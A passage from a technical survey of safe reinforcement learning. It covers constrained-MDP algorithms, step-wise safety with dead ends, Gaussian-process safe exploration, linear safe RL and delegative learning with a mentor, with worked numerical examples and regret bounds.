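Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with sublinear positive violation. They add two small terms to the objective, which together let the policy and the Lagrange multiplier settle down. One rewards the learner for choosing its actions more randomly, so that the policy changes smoothly with the multiplier. When the multiplier is near 291, the learner in the example would gamble with probability close to one half instead of jumping between 0 and 1. The other term pulls the multiplier slightly towards 0 at each update, which damps its movements.

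However, regularizing the Lagrange multiplier makes the policy settle slightly above the threshold. To reduce this error, the algorithm has to use smaller regularization terms in longer runs, which slows learning. The resulting bounds on regret and positive violation are of order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93, so halving the bound on average violation per episode takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. With a bound of order √K, it would take four times as many.

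The method did better in simulations than this rate suggests. In a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, where high rewards tended to come with high costs, the older algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the run. Changing the learning rate affected the speed of its policies' oscillations but not their size. The new algorithm converged to a safe policy. However, Müller and colleagues chose its settings by experiment, because the theoretical values take many episodes to show a benefit.

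*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced the positive violation to order √K. In its algorithm, CPD-PO, the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint is 0 if the latest policy meets the constraint according to optimistic estimates, and (H + 1)/ρ otherwise, where ρ is the Slater margin.

The high penalty is just large enough that violations don't benefit the learner. Suppose a policy exceeds the threshold by v. Mixing it in the right proportion with the policy that has slack ρ produces a safe policy, which cannot earn more than the comparator, so the unsafe policy earns at most vH/ρ more than the comparator. The high penalty subtracts v(H + 1)/ρ for the excess, which leaves the learner at least v/ρ below the comparator. Apart from estimation errors, the total excess is therefore at most ρ times the learner's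 regret in the penalized problem. That regret is of order √K/ρ, so the factors of ρ cancel and the bound is of order √K.

CPD-PO needs ρ, the slack of the safest policy, as an input. A designer who knows no safe policy may find ρ hard to estimate.

### Searching for a safe policy first

CV-OPS, Stradi and colleagues' algorithm for learners without a known safe policy, confines violations to an initial search. During this search, it ignores reward and tries to minimize costs. With several constraints, a second learning rule puts more weight on the one the policies violate most.

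The search ends when the total slack measured so far is too large to be due to chance or to the learning rules' errors. CV-OPS then sets its baseline to a random choice among all the policies it has used. It estimates the baseline's margin as the average measured slack minus an allowance for error, and passes the baseline and this estimate to S-OPS, which keeps every later episode safe with high probability. The estimated margin is at least ρ/2, also with high probability.

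A rough calculation gives the length of the search. After t episodes, the safest policy would have accumulated slack of ρt, and the search has accumulated at least ρt − C√t, where C depends on the size of the problem. The search ends once its slack exceeds about 2C√t, which happens after about (3C/ρ)² episodes. For C = 10 and ρ = 0.1, that is 90,000 episodes. Stradi and colleagues prove a bound for their version with a fourth power instead of a square, because of a logarithmic factor in one of the learning rules. The same values of C and ρ then give 8.1 billion episodes.

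The total violation is "constant" only in that it doesn't depend on K. Nothing limits the cost of any single episode during the search. If cost is the probability of catastrophe and the threshold is 0.001, then ρ is at most 0.001, and even the squared bound allows more than a million episodes of unrestricted risk. MA-OPS finds a good baseline in about 1/(dρ) episodes without any violation, but it has to start from a policy known to be safe, as Zuo and Stradi point out.

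Reducing violation can also reduce reward. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √K must have regret of order √K/ρ in some CMDP. Their SV-OPS algorithm always runs the optimistic candidate policy that S-OPS would mix with its baseline. SV-OPS has violation of order √K and a regret bound that does not depend on ρ. The table omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on S, A and H.

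| Algorithm | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | √K | √K, positive |
| Dual and primal-dual versions of Efroni and colleagues | √K | √K, net |
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | K^0.93, positive |
| CPD-PO | √K/ρ | √K, positive |
| SV-OPS | √K | √K, positive |
| CV-OPS | √K/min(ρ, ρ²) + 1/ρ⁴ | 1/ρ⁴, positive |

### Cheap actions that lead to dead ends

All these algorithms limit the expected cost of an episode. A step-wise constraint instead limits the mean cost of each action to τ, so the learner must also avoid actions that meet this limit but leave it with no safe choice later. Suppose a delivery robot has three steps to get from a depot to its destination, and τ is 0.5.

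| Step | State | Action | Mean cost | Next state | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gate | Either action | 0.1 | End | Yes |
| 3 | Ice | Either action | 0.8 | End | No, too costly |
| 2 | Street | Either action | 0.1 | Gate | Yes |
| 2 | Hill | Continue | 0.1 | Gate (90%) or ice (10%) | No, may lead to ice |
| 2 | Hill | Turn back | 0.7 | Gate | No, too costly |
| 1 | Depot | Road | 0.1 | Street | Yes |
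| 1 | Depot | Short cut | 0.1 | Hill | No, leads to hill |

The table starts with the last step because a backward recursion determines which actions are safe. An action's mean cost must be at most τ, and every state it can lead to must have a safe action at the next step. (At the last step, only the cost matters.)

The ice has no safe action, so continuing over the hill is unsafe. Turning back is too costly, so the hill has no safe action either. Taking the short cut is therefore unsafe, even though any trouble on the ice would come two steps later. The safe subgraph consists of the safe states, their safe actions and the transitions those actions can cause. Here it contains only the route from the depot along the street to the gate.

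### Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration

Zuo and colleagues designed Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration (SVAE) to learn this subgraph and a good policy within it at the same time. The learner needs no safe policy at the start. Each episode has four steps:

1. For each action in each state and at each step h, the learner calculates the lowest plausible cost, which is the average observed cost minus √(2ι/n). Here n is the number of times it has taken the action, and ι is log(32S²AHK/δ).
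2. It repeats the backward recursion with these low estimates and with only the next states it has observed. The actions that pass are its candidates.
3. In the same backward pass, it calculates an optimistic value for each action from the average reward, the estimated value of the next state and a bonus for uncertainty.
4. It runs the policy that takes the candidate with the highest value in each state. If a state has no candidates, it considers all actions there.

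With high probability, the candidates always include every safe action. They also include every action the learner has never tried, so SVAE treats an action as safe until the data contradict this. For the delivery robot, with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ι is about 20.7. Even an action that has a cost of 1 every time remains a candidate until the learner has taken it 166 times.

The bonus in step 3 is smaller when the observed rewards and next-state values vary little, which avoids unnecessary exploration. Zuo and colleagues do not use observed variance this way for costs, because if an action has a rare but very high cost, its observed costs may not vary at all until that cost occurs.

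### How much regret and violation to expect

Two properties of the problem determine SVAE's regret. The first is how much the total reward of an episode varies under safe policies. Var* is the largest such variance, and V is the variance that the learner actually encounters before its first unsafe action in each episode, summed over the run. The second property is how hard it is to rule out the unsafe actions. If an action's cost exceeds τ by g, its difficulty is 1/g², roughly the number of trials needed to detect the excess. If the action is unsafe only because it can lead to an unsafe state, its difficulty is the total difficulty of that state's actions divided by the probability of getting there. (If there are several such states, the easiest one counts.)

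On the ice, both actions exceed τ by 0.3, so the total difficulty there is 2/0.09, or about 22. Continuing over the hill leads to the ice only 10% of the time, so its difficulty is 222. Turning back adds 1/0.04, or 25, so the difficulty of ruling out the short cut is about 247. If the chance of reaching the ice were 0.1%, that difficulty would be about 22,000.

Let κ be the sum of these difficulties over all unsafe actions in states that a safe policy can reach. Here κ is 247, because the short cut is the only such action. With probability at least 1 − δ, SVAE's regret against the best safe policy is of order

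√(SAH · min(V, K · Var*)) + S · √(AH³ · min(K, κ)) + S²AH²,

up to logarithmic factors. If the robot's rewards are not random, its only safe route always earns the same total, so Var* is 0 and the first term disappears. The second stops growing once K exceeds κ. A safety constraint can thus make learning easier by excluding the routes with random outcomes. In the worst case, regret is of order S√(AH³K).

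The violation, which adds up every action's excess over τ, is of order

H√(SAK) + S²AH².

The bound is much better if every action with a cost above τ exceeds it by at least some gap Δ. The total violation is then of order SAH/Δ + S²AH² and grows only logarithmically with K. The learner needs about 1/g² trials to exclude an action that exceeds τ by g, and each trial adds g to the violation. Each such action therefore adds about 1/g in total, which is at most 1/Δ. The learner does not need to know Δ.

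Zuo and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm and a wide range of values of v and κ, there is a CMDP with Var* close to v where expected regret is at least of order

√(SAHKv) + √(SAH · min(K, κ)).

Learning which actions are safe therefore adds regret even when variance is low. The first term of the lower bound matches the upper bound when K · Var* is the smaller of the two variance measures. The second term is smaller than its counterpart in the upper bound by a factor of H√S, so it may be possible to tighten the bounds. This result concerns regret and does not establish the least possible violation. A separate result for tree-shaped problems shows that any reliable test needs a number of trials proportional to an action's difficulty to rule that action out.

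### Simulated tests

Zuo and colleagues tested SVAE on small artificial problems with 10,000 episodes each. In the largest problem, an agent had 20 steps to cross a five-by-five grid from left to right. In the middle three rows, any move that could cross between the third and fourth columns exceeded the cost limit, so a safe route had to use the top or bottom row. SVAE's total violation was 1,426. The total was 1,546 for SUCBVI, an earlier algorithm for step-wise constraints, and 2,816 for an algorithm that ignored costs. SVAE's expected violation per episode fell from 0.383 in the first 500 episodes to 0.047 in the last 500.

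SVAE's regret in this test was about −2,400. Even in the last 500 episodes it earned slightly more than the best safe policy, because it was still breaking the constraint. If we count only the episodes in which it earned less than that policy, its regret was about 1,400, compared with 2,600 for SUCBVI.

Another test varied the chance that an attractive action led to a dead end. When this chance fell from 40% to 5%, the learner took longer to find the danger and took the action 932 times on average instead of 117. It still reached the dead end about 47 times, so the total violation was about the same.

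The recursion greatly reduced total violation in a five-step problem with a dead end three transitions after the start. SVAE stopped entering the branch leading to the dead end as soon as it had ruled out both actions there, and its total violation was 12. A version that evaluated each action only by its own cost re-entered the branch about 9,900 times and had a total violation of 1,994.

Zuo and colleagues did not use the margins from the theorems in these tests, so the guarantees do not cover the versions that produced these results. They multiplied the margin on costs by 0.30 in the grid and by 0.17 in the other tests. The 0.17 multiplier alone cuts the number of trials needed to exclude an action by a factor of about 35.

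### What earlier step-wise results assume

Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed SUCBVI, and Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed a related algorithm, LSVI-AE. According to Zuo and colleagues, both limit the total step-wise violation without a known safe policy, but under stronger assumptions about costs or safe actions.

Xiong and colleagues assume that cost depends only on the state, so on the hill, continuing and turning back would have to cost the same. Wei and colleagues assume that every state has an acceptable action at every step, which rules out dead ends like the ice and makes the backward recursion unnecessary. But they cover linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, so the learner doesn't need a separate estimate for every state. SVAE requires a finite set of states and at least one safe policy from the starting state. Where the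 assumptions overlap, its violation bounds match those of the two earlier algorithms.

### Whether the harm can happen twice

These bounds are useful only if the system can survive the harm being summed more than once. If a cost of 1 in the grid problem represents a collision, 1,426 collisions beyond the permitted rate in 200,000 steps may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner. But if one collision destroys the robot, the total is meaningless. At the initial rate of 0.383 collisions per episode, the robot would probably not last ten episodes, too few for the improvement that the theorem guarantees.

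Whether a violation is recoverable should be judged for whoever suffers the harm as well as for the learner. In a medical trial, the learner starts each episode with a new patient, so it can continue after a fatal error and its cumulative violation can be sublinear, but the patient who died cannot recover.

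## Exploring outward from states known to be safe

A learner that must never cause harm cannot find out whether an action is dangerous by trying it. It can still learn about the action indirectly if danger follows a pattern. A rover that measures the slope under its wheels also learns something about the ground a metre ahead, because slopes rarely change abruptly. The methods in this section start from a small set of safe states or actions. They assume that danger varies smoothly or follows a known formula, and they enlarge the set only where the data certify that the next state or action is safe. (Learners that can ask a mentor rely on a related assumption about similar states.)

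These methods need a warning signal that the learner can measure while it is still safe, such as a slope, a temperature or the distance to an obstacle. They can't rely on a cost that stays at 0 until the catastrophe happens.

### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety neither by reward nor by a list of forbidden outcomes, but by whether the learner can still get home. The learner has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. It leaves its home state and follows an outbound policy until a recall at some random time, then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is safe at level 1 − δ if there is a return policy for which

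P(the learner gets back to its home state) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability covers the belief, the recall time and any randomness in the environment. For example, a helicopter with a safety level of 0.98 has a 98% chance of landing safely when the experiment ends. In the paper, δ stands for the safety level itself.

The learner must choose one return policy for all the MDPs it considers possible. Suppose that after a certain move, the way home leads left in half of these MDPs and right in the other half, and a wrong turn is final. A way home always exists, but the learner has only an even chance of taking it. The learner also cannot plan with an average of the MDPs, because that can overstate its chance of returning. Suppose a rover can return only by climbing a slope that is either climbable or not, with equal odds. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps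 trying eventually gets out, when in fact there is a 50% chance that it never will.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether safe policies exist is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof uses one of these problems, 3SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. An example of a clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the corresponding MDP, the way home passes one checkpoint per clause. The learner considers every assignment equally likely. At each checkpoint it picks one of the clause's three options, and it gets through only if that option is true. Under the simple policy of going to the far end and waiting there for the recall, the learner has some chance of getting home only if an assignment satisfies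 every clause, so anyone who could check the safety of this policy could also solve 3SAT.

They therefore solve a stricter problem that is easier to compute, using the averaged MDP but subtracting a penalty for each uncertain move. For a move that always works with probability p and otherwise never works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even chance and about 0.02 for p = 0.99. With these penalties, the calculated chance of getting home is never higher than the true one, so every policy that passes the test is safe. Some safe policies fail it because in practice the penalty was about twice as large as necessary.

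The learner first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the best penalized chance of getting home from each state. It then solves a CMDP to find the outbound policy that explores most while meeting the safety level. It repeats both calculations after every move.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in a simulation based on height data from Mars. A rover had 15,000 steps to explore an area of 2 km by 1 km, divided into 20-metre squares. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in one. It reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its terrain model by 3,214, compared with 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 at 0.70. A rover that used the averaged model without penalties did as badly as the one without a constraint. Planning a step took about 6 seconds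 at a level of 0.98 and 1.6 seconds without the constraint.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) point out in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that this kind of safety level applies to each decision separately, so the risk accumulates over the run.

Returnability also rules out irreversible improvements. In the gambling example, the good state gives a reward of 1 on every step, but the learner cannot return home from it, so this definition treats it like a trap.

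### A Gaussian process model of danger

SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, combines returnability with a limit that the designer sets. It assumes that the learner knows where every action leads and that no outcome is random, so only the danger is unknown. Each state s has a safety value f(s), which the learner can measure with some noise when it is there. A state is safe if f(s) is at least 0. (A designer with a different threshold can subtract it from f.)

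The learner models f as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel specifies how closely the values of any two states are related. After t measurements, the process gives an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state, including those the learner has never visited. The learner calculates the interval μ(s) ± √β · σ(s) and keeps only the part that is consistent with its earlier intervals for that state. We can call the ends of the remaining interval l(s) and u(s). All the intervals contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

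β = 2B + 300 · Γ · log³(t/δ).

Γ is the maximum information gain from t measurements. B is an upper bound on the squared norm of f, which measures how rough f is relative to the kernel. The learner must also know a Lipschitz constant L such that the safety values of two states a distance x apart differ by at most Lx.

A new state s joins the certified set if it meets three conditions:

- **Safe:** some state s′ in the current set has l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ 0.
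- **Reachable:** a single action leads from the current set to s.
- **Returnable:** a path of any length leads from s back to the current set, through states that meet the safety condition.

To choose where to measure next, the learner considers only expanders, which are certified states where a favourable measurement could certify a new state. Formally, s is an expander if u(s) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ 0 for some s′ that does not yet meet the safety condition. The learner takes the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest interval, measures the safety value there and updates the model. It stops when no expanders remain or when all their intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

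### An example with six states

Suppose six states lie in a row, one metre apart, and the learner can step left or right. Only state 1 is known to be safe at the start. The Lipschitz constant L is 2 per metre. For simplicity, the learner measures each value to within 0.5 and uses only L to predict the values of other states.

| State | True safety value | Reward per step | Lower bound once measured | Resulting lower bound for the next state |
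|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.1 | not measured | |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | not measured | |

After measuring state 1, the learner knows that f(1) is at least 2.5, so f(2) must be at least 0.5. State 2 is also one step away, with a safe way back, so the learner adds it to the safe set. It adds states 3 and 4 in the same way. The measurement at state 4 guarantees only that f(5) is at least −1.5, which is too low to certify state 5 as safe. Even the upper bound of 1.5 for state 4 could not certify state 5, because 1.5 − 2 is negative. No expanders remain, so exploration ends with states 1 to 4. State 6 is safe and has the highest reward, but the learner cannot reach it without crossing state 5.

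If state 4 lay below a ledge the learner could not climb, it would fail the returnability condition, and the set would end at state 3.

### Complete exploration first, reward afterwards

Let R_ε be the largest set that a learner could certify by applying the three conditions repeatedly if it knew the safety value of each certified state to within ε. R_0 is the corresponding set for exact knowledge. In the example, both sets consist of states 1 to 4 for any ε below 1. Turchetta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never visits an unsafe state, and that after at most t* measurements its certified set includes all of R_ε and nothing outside R_0. Here t* is the smallest number for which

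t*/(β · Γ) ≥ C · |R_0|/ε²,

where |R_0| is the number of states in R_0, C depends only on the noise, and β and Γ take their values after t* measurements.

This theorem guarantees that the learner fully explores the states it can safely reach, but it does not give a regret rate. The learner ignores reward while it explores, and t* does not include the steps it takes between measurements.

In a simulation with a more detailed map of Mars, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. The rover quickly reached a state with no safe way out when the returnability condition was removed, and it crossed the edge of a crater when the safety condition was removed. However, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 in these tests, whereas the theorem requires a β of at least 238,000 for δ = 0.05 and 525 measurements, even if Γ is only 1. A β that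 large would make the intervals more than 300 times as wide.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a second stage, in which the learner stays inside the certified set and plans with optimistic estimates of the reward. Wachi and Sui prove that the value of the learner's policy is within a certain margin of the best policy's value on all but t* steps. Their t* also depends on the diameter of the MDP, which accounts for travel time. This PAC-MDP guarantee does not imply sublinear regret, because it allows the learner to fall short by the full margin on every other step.

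Complete exploration can waste time on states with little reward, so Wachi and Sui also give a rule for stopping early. The learner plans as if every possibly safe state were safe, assuming the highest plausible rewards outside the certified set and the lowest plausible rewards inside it. If even this plan stays inside the set, further exploration is not worthwhile, and the learner switches to maximizing reward.

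### Regret bounds without unsafe steps

Regret bounds for learners that never take an unsafe step require stronger assumptions about the form of the danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) assume a linear MDP with m known features, in which mean costs are also linear functions of the features. The mean cost of each step must be at most τ. In each state, the learner knows one safe action and its cost. The input margin d is the smallest gap between these known costs and τ.

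The cost formula for each step of the episode has only m unknown weights, so measuring one action's cost can also provide information about the costs of others. The learner estimates the weights by least squares and calculates each action's highest plausible cost. It then chooses the action with the highest optimistic value among those whose highest plausible cost is at most τ.

The theorem also assumes star-convexity, which means that every point on the line segment between the features of the known safe action and those of any other action corresponds to an available action. Suppose that driving straight has a cost of 0.2, a sharp turn could cost as much as 1, and τ is 0.5. A turn three-eighths as sharp then costs at most 0.2 + 3/8 · 0.8 = 0.5, so the learner can try it immediately. The arithmetic is the same as for the mixtures in S-OPS, but S-OPS sometimes runs a policy that exceeds the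 threshold, while the milder turn stays within it.

Amani and colleagues show with a small example why intermediate actions matter. Two actions with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both safe, but the learner only knows that the first one is. Measuring the first action's cost reveals nothing about the weight of the second feature, so the learner repeats the first action forever, even though the second has a higher reward. They also give an algorithm that chooses randomly between actions and limits the average cost. It doesn't need star-convexity, but the cost of a single action can exceed τ.

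*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) identifies an error in the regret proof of Amani and colleagues. The proof uses a step from unconstrained learning, where the set of available actions never changes. With a safety constraint, this set depends on the data, and a small change in the estimated weights can exclude the best action. Roknilamouki and colleagues repaired the proof for star-convex problems, which added a factor of √log(1/d) to the bound.

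They also cover some problems where the actions fall into separate groups. In their example, a car at a junction can wait for traffic to pass or accelerate to merge ahead of it, but anything in between could cause a collision. The learner begins with random actions very close to the known safe one. Since cost is linear, these actions also reveal the cost of distant ones, so the learner can switch from waiting to accelerating without trying the dangerous actions in between. The method requires a full range of small variations on the known safe action, and a slightly milder version of every action near the cost limit. In their simulation the learner never violated its constraint, which was only to stay in the lane, while a separately trained module blocked any action that would cause a collision.

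The linear methods so far assume that every state has a safe action, which rules out dead ends. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) allows unsafe states. The learner starts with a seed subgraph, a set of states and actions within which it can safely complete an episode. Like SVAE, it works backwards from the last step to determine which actions are safe, but it uses the highest plausible costs instead of the lowest, so with high probability it never takes an unsafe action.

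The learner must know in advance which states each action can lead to, though not how likely each state is. If it wrongly believed that an action could lead to an unsafe state, it would never try that action, and if it overlooked an unsafe state, it might end up there. Shi and colleagues also assume star-convexity, known rewards, and rewards and transitions that change gradually with the features.

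The table omits logarithmic factors in K. Δ is the seed's margin minus an allowance for differences in cost between an action's possible next states.

| Result | Regret |
|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues, original analysis | H³ · √(m³K)/d |
| Roknilamouki and colleagues, star-convex | (1 + 1/d) · H² · √(m³K · log(1/d)) |
| Roknilamouki and colleagues, separate groups | the same, plus a one-off loss from the initial phase |
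| Shi and colleagues | H³ · √(m³K)/Δ |

Shi and colleagues also prove that for large enough K, any safe algorithm must have regret of at least order mH√K or H/Δ², whichever is larger, in some problem. Halving the margin Δ quadruples H/Δ². Like other limits on mean cost, their safety constraint can allow an action that might cause a catastrophe.

### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

Suppose the designer of the six-state example assumes an L of 1 instead of 2. After measuring state 2, the learner concludes that state 5, three metres away, has a safety value of at least 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. After exploring the first four states, it targets state 5 next because the interval there is the widest. State 5's true safety value is −1. The learner could not have detected the mistake from its earlier measurements, because they are all consistent with an L of 1, given their margins of error.

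*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines the same problem in SafeOpt, the method on which SafeMDP builds. SafeOpt chooses settings, such as those of a robot's controller, without having to travel between states. To the authors' knowledge, every implementation had replaced the theoretical intervals with rules of thumb, which invalidates the safety guarantee. Setting β to 2 in the SafeMDP experiments is a similar shortcut.

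The limit B on the norm is especially hard to choose. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers cannot currently derive it from what they typically know about a system, so nobody can ensure that algorithms relying on it are safe in practice. Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, whose safety does not depend on B. LoSBO still needs L, but engineers can interpret L as a maximum rate of change.

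Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from data instead. They generate many random functions that fit the measurements and use their norms to set a limit that the true norm is unlikely to exceed. Their theorem assumes that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, an assumption the designer cannot easily check either.

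*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents a method that keeps the proportion of unsafe trials below a target, even if the kernel is wrong, instead of trying to avoid every violation. One experiment used a target of 30%, which might be acceptable for minor discomfort but not for irreparable harm.

### Good states beyond an unsafe gap

An overly cautious assumption does not endanger the learner, but it can hide a large loss of reward. With an L of 4, the learner in the example could conclude only that f(2) is at least −1.5, so it would never leave state 1, where the reward is 0.1 per step. Wachi and Sui compare the learner with the best policy that stays within R_ε. Because R_ε also depends on L, that policy would be confined to state 1 too, and the learner would appear to perform perfectly.

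With the correct L of 2, the comparator goes to state 4 and receives a reward of 0.5 per step. A learner that does the same has no regret, although state 6 gives twice the reward. Turchetta and colleagues argue that R_ε contains everything an algorithm can hope to certify without visiting an unsafe state. That makes it a fair standard for judging the algorithm, but the designer still misses the extra reward. The designer cannot add state 6 to the initial set, because the theorem requires a path within that set between any two of its states. The designer would have to start a separate learner on the far side, as a space agency might land a second rover beyond a canyon.

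The comparator can also leave out safe policies. Suppose that f(5) were 0.5 instead of −1. A policy could then safely pass through state 5 to state 6, but the measurement at state 4 still could not certify state 5, so R_ε would be unchanged. The linear methods use a stricter comparator, the best of all safe policies. By that standard, a learner that stayed in state 4 would have linear regret if f(5) were 0.5, but none in the long run if f(5) were −1.

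## Bayesian learners that hand doubtful decisions to a mentor

A learner that relies on measurements can certify an action as safe only if there is some warning of danger, but a mentor who already knows what is safe can help even without a warning. The learners in this section ask a mentor when they are in doubt. Most are Bayesian, meaning that they start with a prior probability for each environment they consider possible and update these probabilities with every observation. The prior also covers the mentor's behaviour, so the learner can learn about danger from what the mentor does.

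### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy calls this approach delegative reinforcement learning and proves a regret bound for a single run without resets. The learner starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each consisting of transition probabilities and a policy for the mentor. The learner knows the states, actions and rewards, which are the same under every hypothesis. On each step, the learner either acts or asks the mentor to act, and an action has the same effect whoever takes it. The learner then observes the new state and, if the mentor acted, the mentor's action.

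Under every hypothesis, the mentor must meet two conditions, which Kosoy calls ε-sanity:

- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward the learner can expect (Kosoy's definition of a catastrophe).
- In every state, there is a long-run optimal action that the mentor takes with probability above ε.

The algorithm divides the run into intervals of M steps and works as follows:

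1. At the start of an interval, the learner samples a hypothesis according to its current probabilities. It plans with an optimal policy for that hypothesis, choosing only actions that the mentor would take with probability above ε.
2. Before each step, it checks the planned action against every surviving hypothesis. If the mentor might take the action under all of them, the learner takes it. If the probability is 0 under even one, the learner asks the mentor.
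3. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η and rescales the rest.

If the learner drops the sampled hypothesis partway through an interval, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, or asks the mentor if none does.

The check works because the real mentor never takes an unsafe action. As long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, any action that passes the check is one the real mentor might take, so it is safe.

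### Two hypotheses, step by step

Suppose a machine can be idle, running or broken, and the learner earns 1 on each step that the machine runs. The actions are a, b and waiting, which leaves the machine idle. Under the hypothesis "A-safe", action a runs the machine and b breaks it forever. Under "B-safe", b runs the machine and a breaks it forever. The mentor waits 80% of the time and otherwise takes whichever action runs the machine. After each step, a lamp on the machine is green with probability 0.8 under A-safe and 0.2 under B-safe. The threshold η is 0.05, and A-safe is true.

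| Step | Planned action | Who acts | Action taken | Lamp | Probability of A-safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | Mentor | Wait | Green | 0.80 |
| 2 | b | Mentor | Wait | Green | 0.94 |
| 3 | b | Mentor | Wait | Green | 0.98, then 1 |
| 4 | None | Learner | a or wait | | 1 |

The learner samples B-safe, so it plans to take b. The mentor would never take b under A-safe, so the learner asks. The mentor waits, which doesn't change the odds because waiting is equally likely under both hypotheses, but each green light multiplies the odds in favour of A-safe by four. After three green lights the odds are 64 to 1. The probability of B-safe is then about 0.015, and the learner drops that hypothesis. From the next interval on, it can only sample A-safe, and it takes a on every step. If the mentor had taken a on one of the first three steps, that alone would have ruled out B-safe.

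In this run, the learner starts taking action a without ever having seen the mentor take it. If B-safe were true, the lamp would mislead the learner into taking a and breaking the machine with probability at most 1/65. A lower threshold reduces this risk but leads to more queries.

The learner eventually earns 1 per step, while the mentor earns 0.2. It can do better than its mentor because it learns from the mentor which actions are safe and uses its own model to choose the best of them. Asking the mentor on every step would be safe, but Kosoy points out that it can give linear regret, because even a mentor who acts at random can be ε-sane if every action is safe.

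### The regret and query bounds

Kosoy multiplies discounted reward by 1 − γ, so regret lies between 0 and 1. If γ is close enough to 1, then whichever hypothesis is true, the regret against the best policy overall is at most

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (W + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

C is a constant. W measures how much reward a repairable mistake can lose, averaged over the hypotheses, and is closely related to the span. For any number n, the probability of more than n queries is at most this regret bound plus

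(C/n) · (N⁶ · (ln N)³ · (1/ε + A)³/(1 − γ))^(1/4).

The number of queries is therefore of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), except in the unlikely case that the learner drops the true hypothesis.

Without the factor of 1 − γ, total regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), which corresponds to T^(3/4) for a run of T steps. If the effective horizon grows from a thousand steps to a million, the bound on total regret grows by a factor of 178 and the number of queries by a factor of 5.6.

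The bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses, N. If each of 20 states has two actions, either of which could be the fatal one, there are 2^20 hypotheses, or about a million. The factor N^(6/4) is then about a billion. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the number of states and actions are possible but leaves them to future work.

### Why the bound holds

The proof first bounds the average regret over all N hypotheses by a constant times the sum of four terms:

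- **ηN**, for the risk of dropping the true hypothesis.
- **W/M**, for repairable mistakes. While the true hypothesis survives, the learner takes only safe actions, so the worst it can do in an interval is to end in a state from which recovery takes time. Each interval adds at most about (1 − γ)W to the regret, and about 1/((1 − γ)M) intervals matter under discounting.
- **√((1 − γ) · M · ln N/η)**, for following the wrong hypothesis. If this leads to lower rewards than the true hypothesis would, the rewards themselves are evidence about which hypothesis is true. The information gained is proportional to at least the square of the loss, which explains the square root.
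- **(1 − γ) · M · ln N · (1/ε + A)/η²**, for intervals in which the learner asks the mentor, who may choose a poor action.

The last term depends on the number of queries, which is limited because each query is informative. Suppose the learner asks because its planned action fails the check. The mentor takes this action with probability above ε under the sampled hypothesis, but never takes it under some other hypothesis, and both hypotheses have probability at least η. Observing the mentor therefore provides, on average, information of order at least ηε. The learner's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of queries is of order ln N/(ηε).

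This argument requires that the true hypothesis never drops out. Kosoy therefore analyses an imaginary version of the problem, in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever its probability would fall below η. The two versions differ only if this signal occurs, which has probability at most η(N − 1).

If η is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and M to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms are of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). Turning the bound on the average over hypotheses into a bound for each hypothesis adds another factor of N.

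### Whether the regret must be linear

Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) allows for a mentor who can make fatal mistakes. Only the mentor knows the rewards. The mentor is roughly a "soft maximizer" who prefers better actions but may take any action with some probability.

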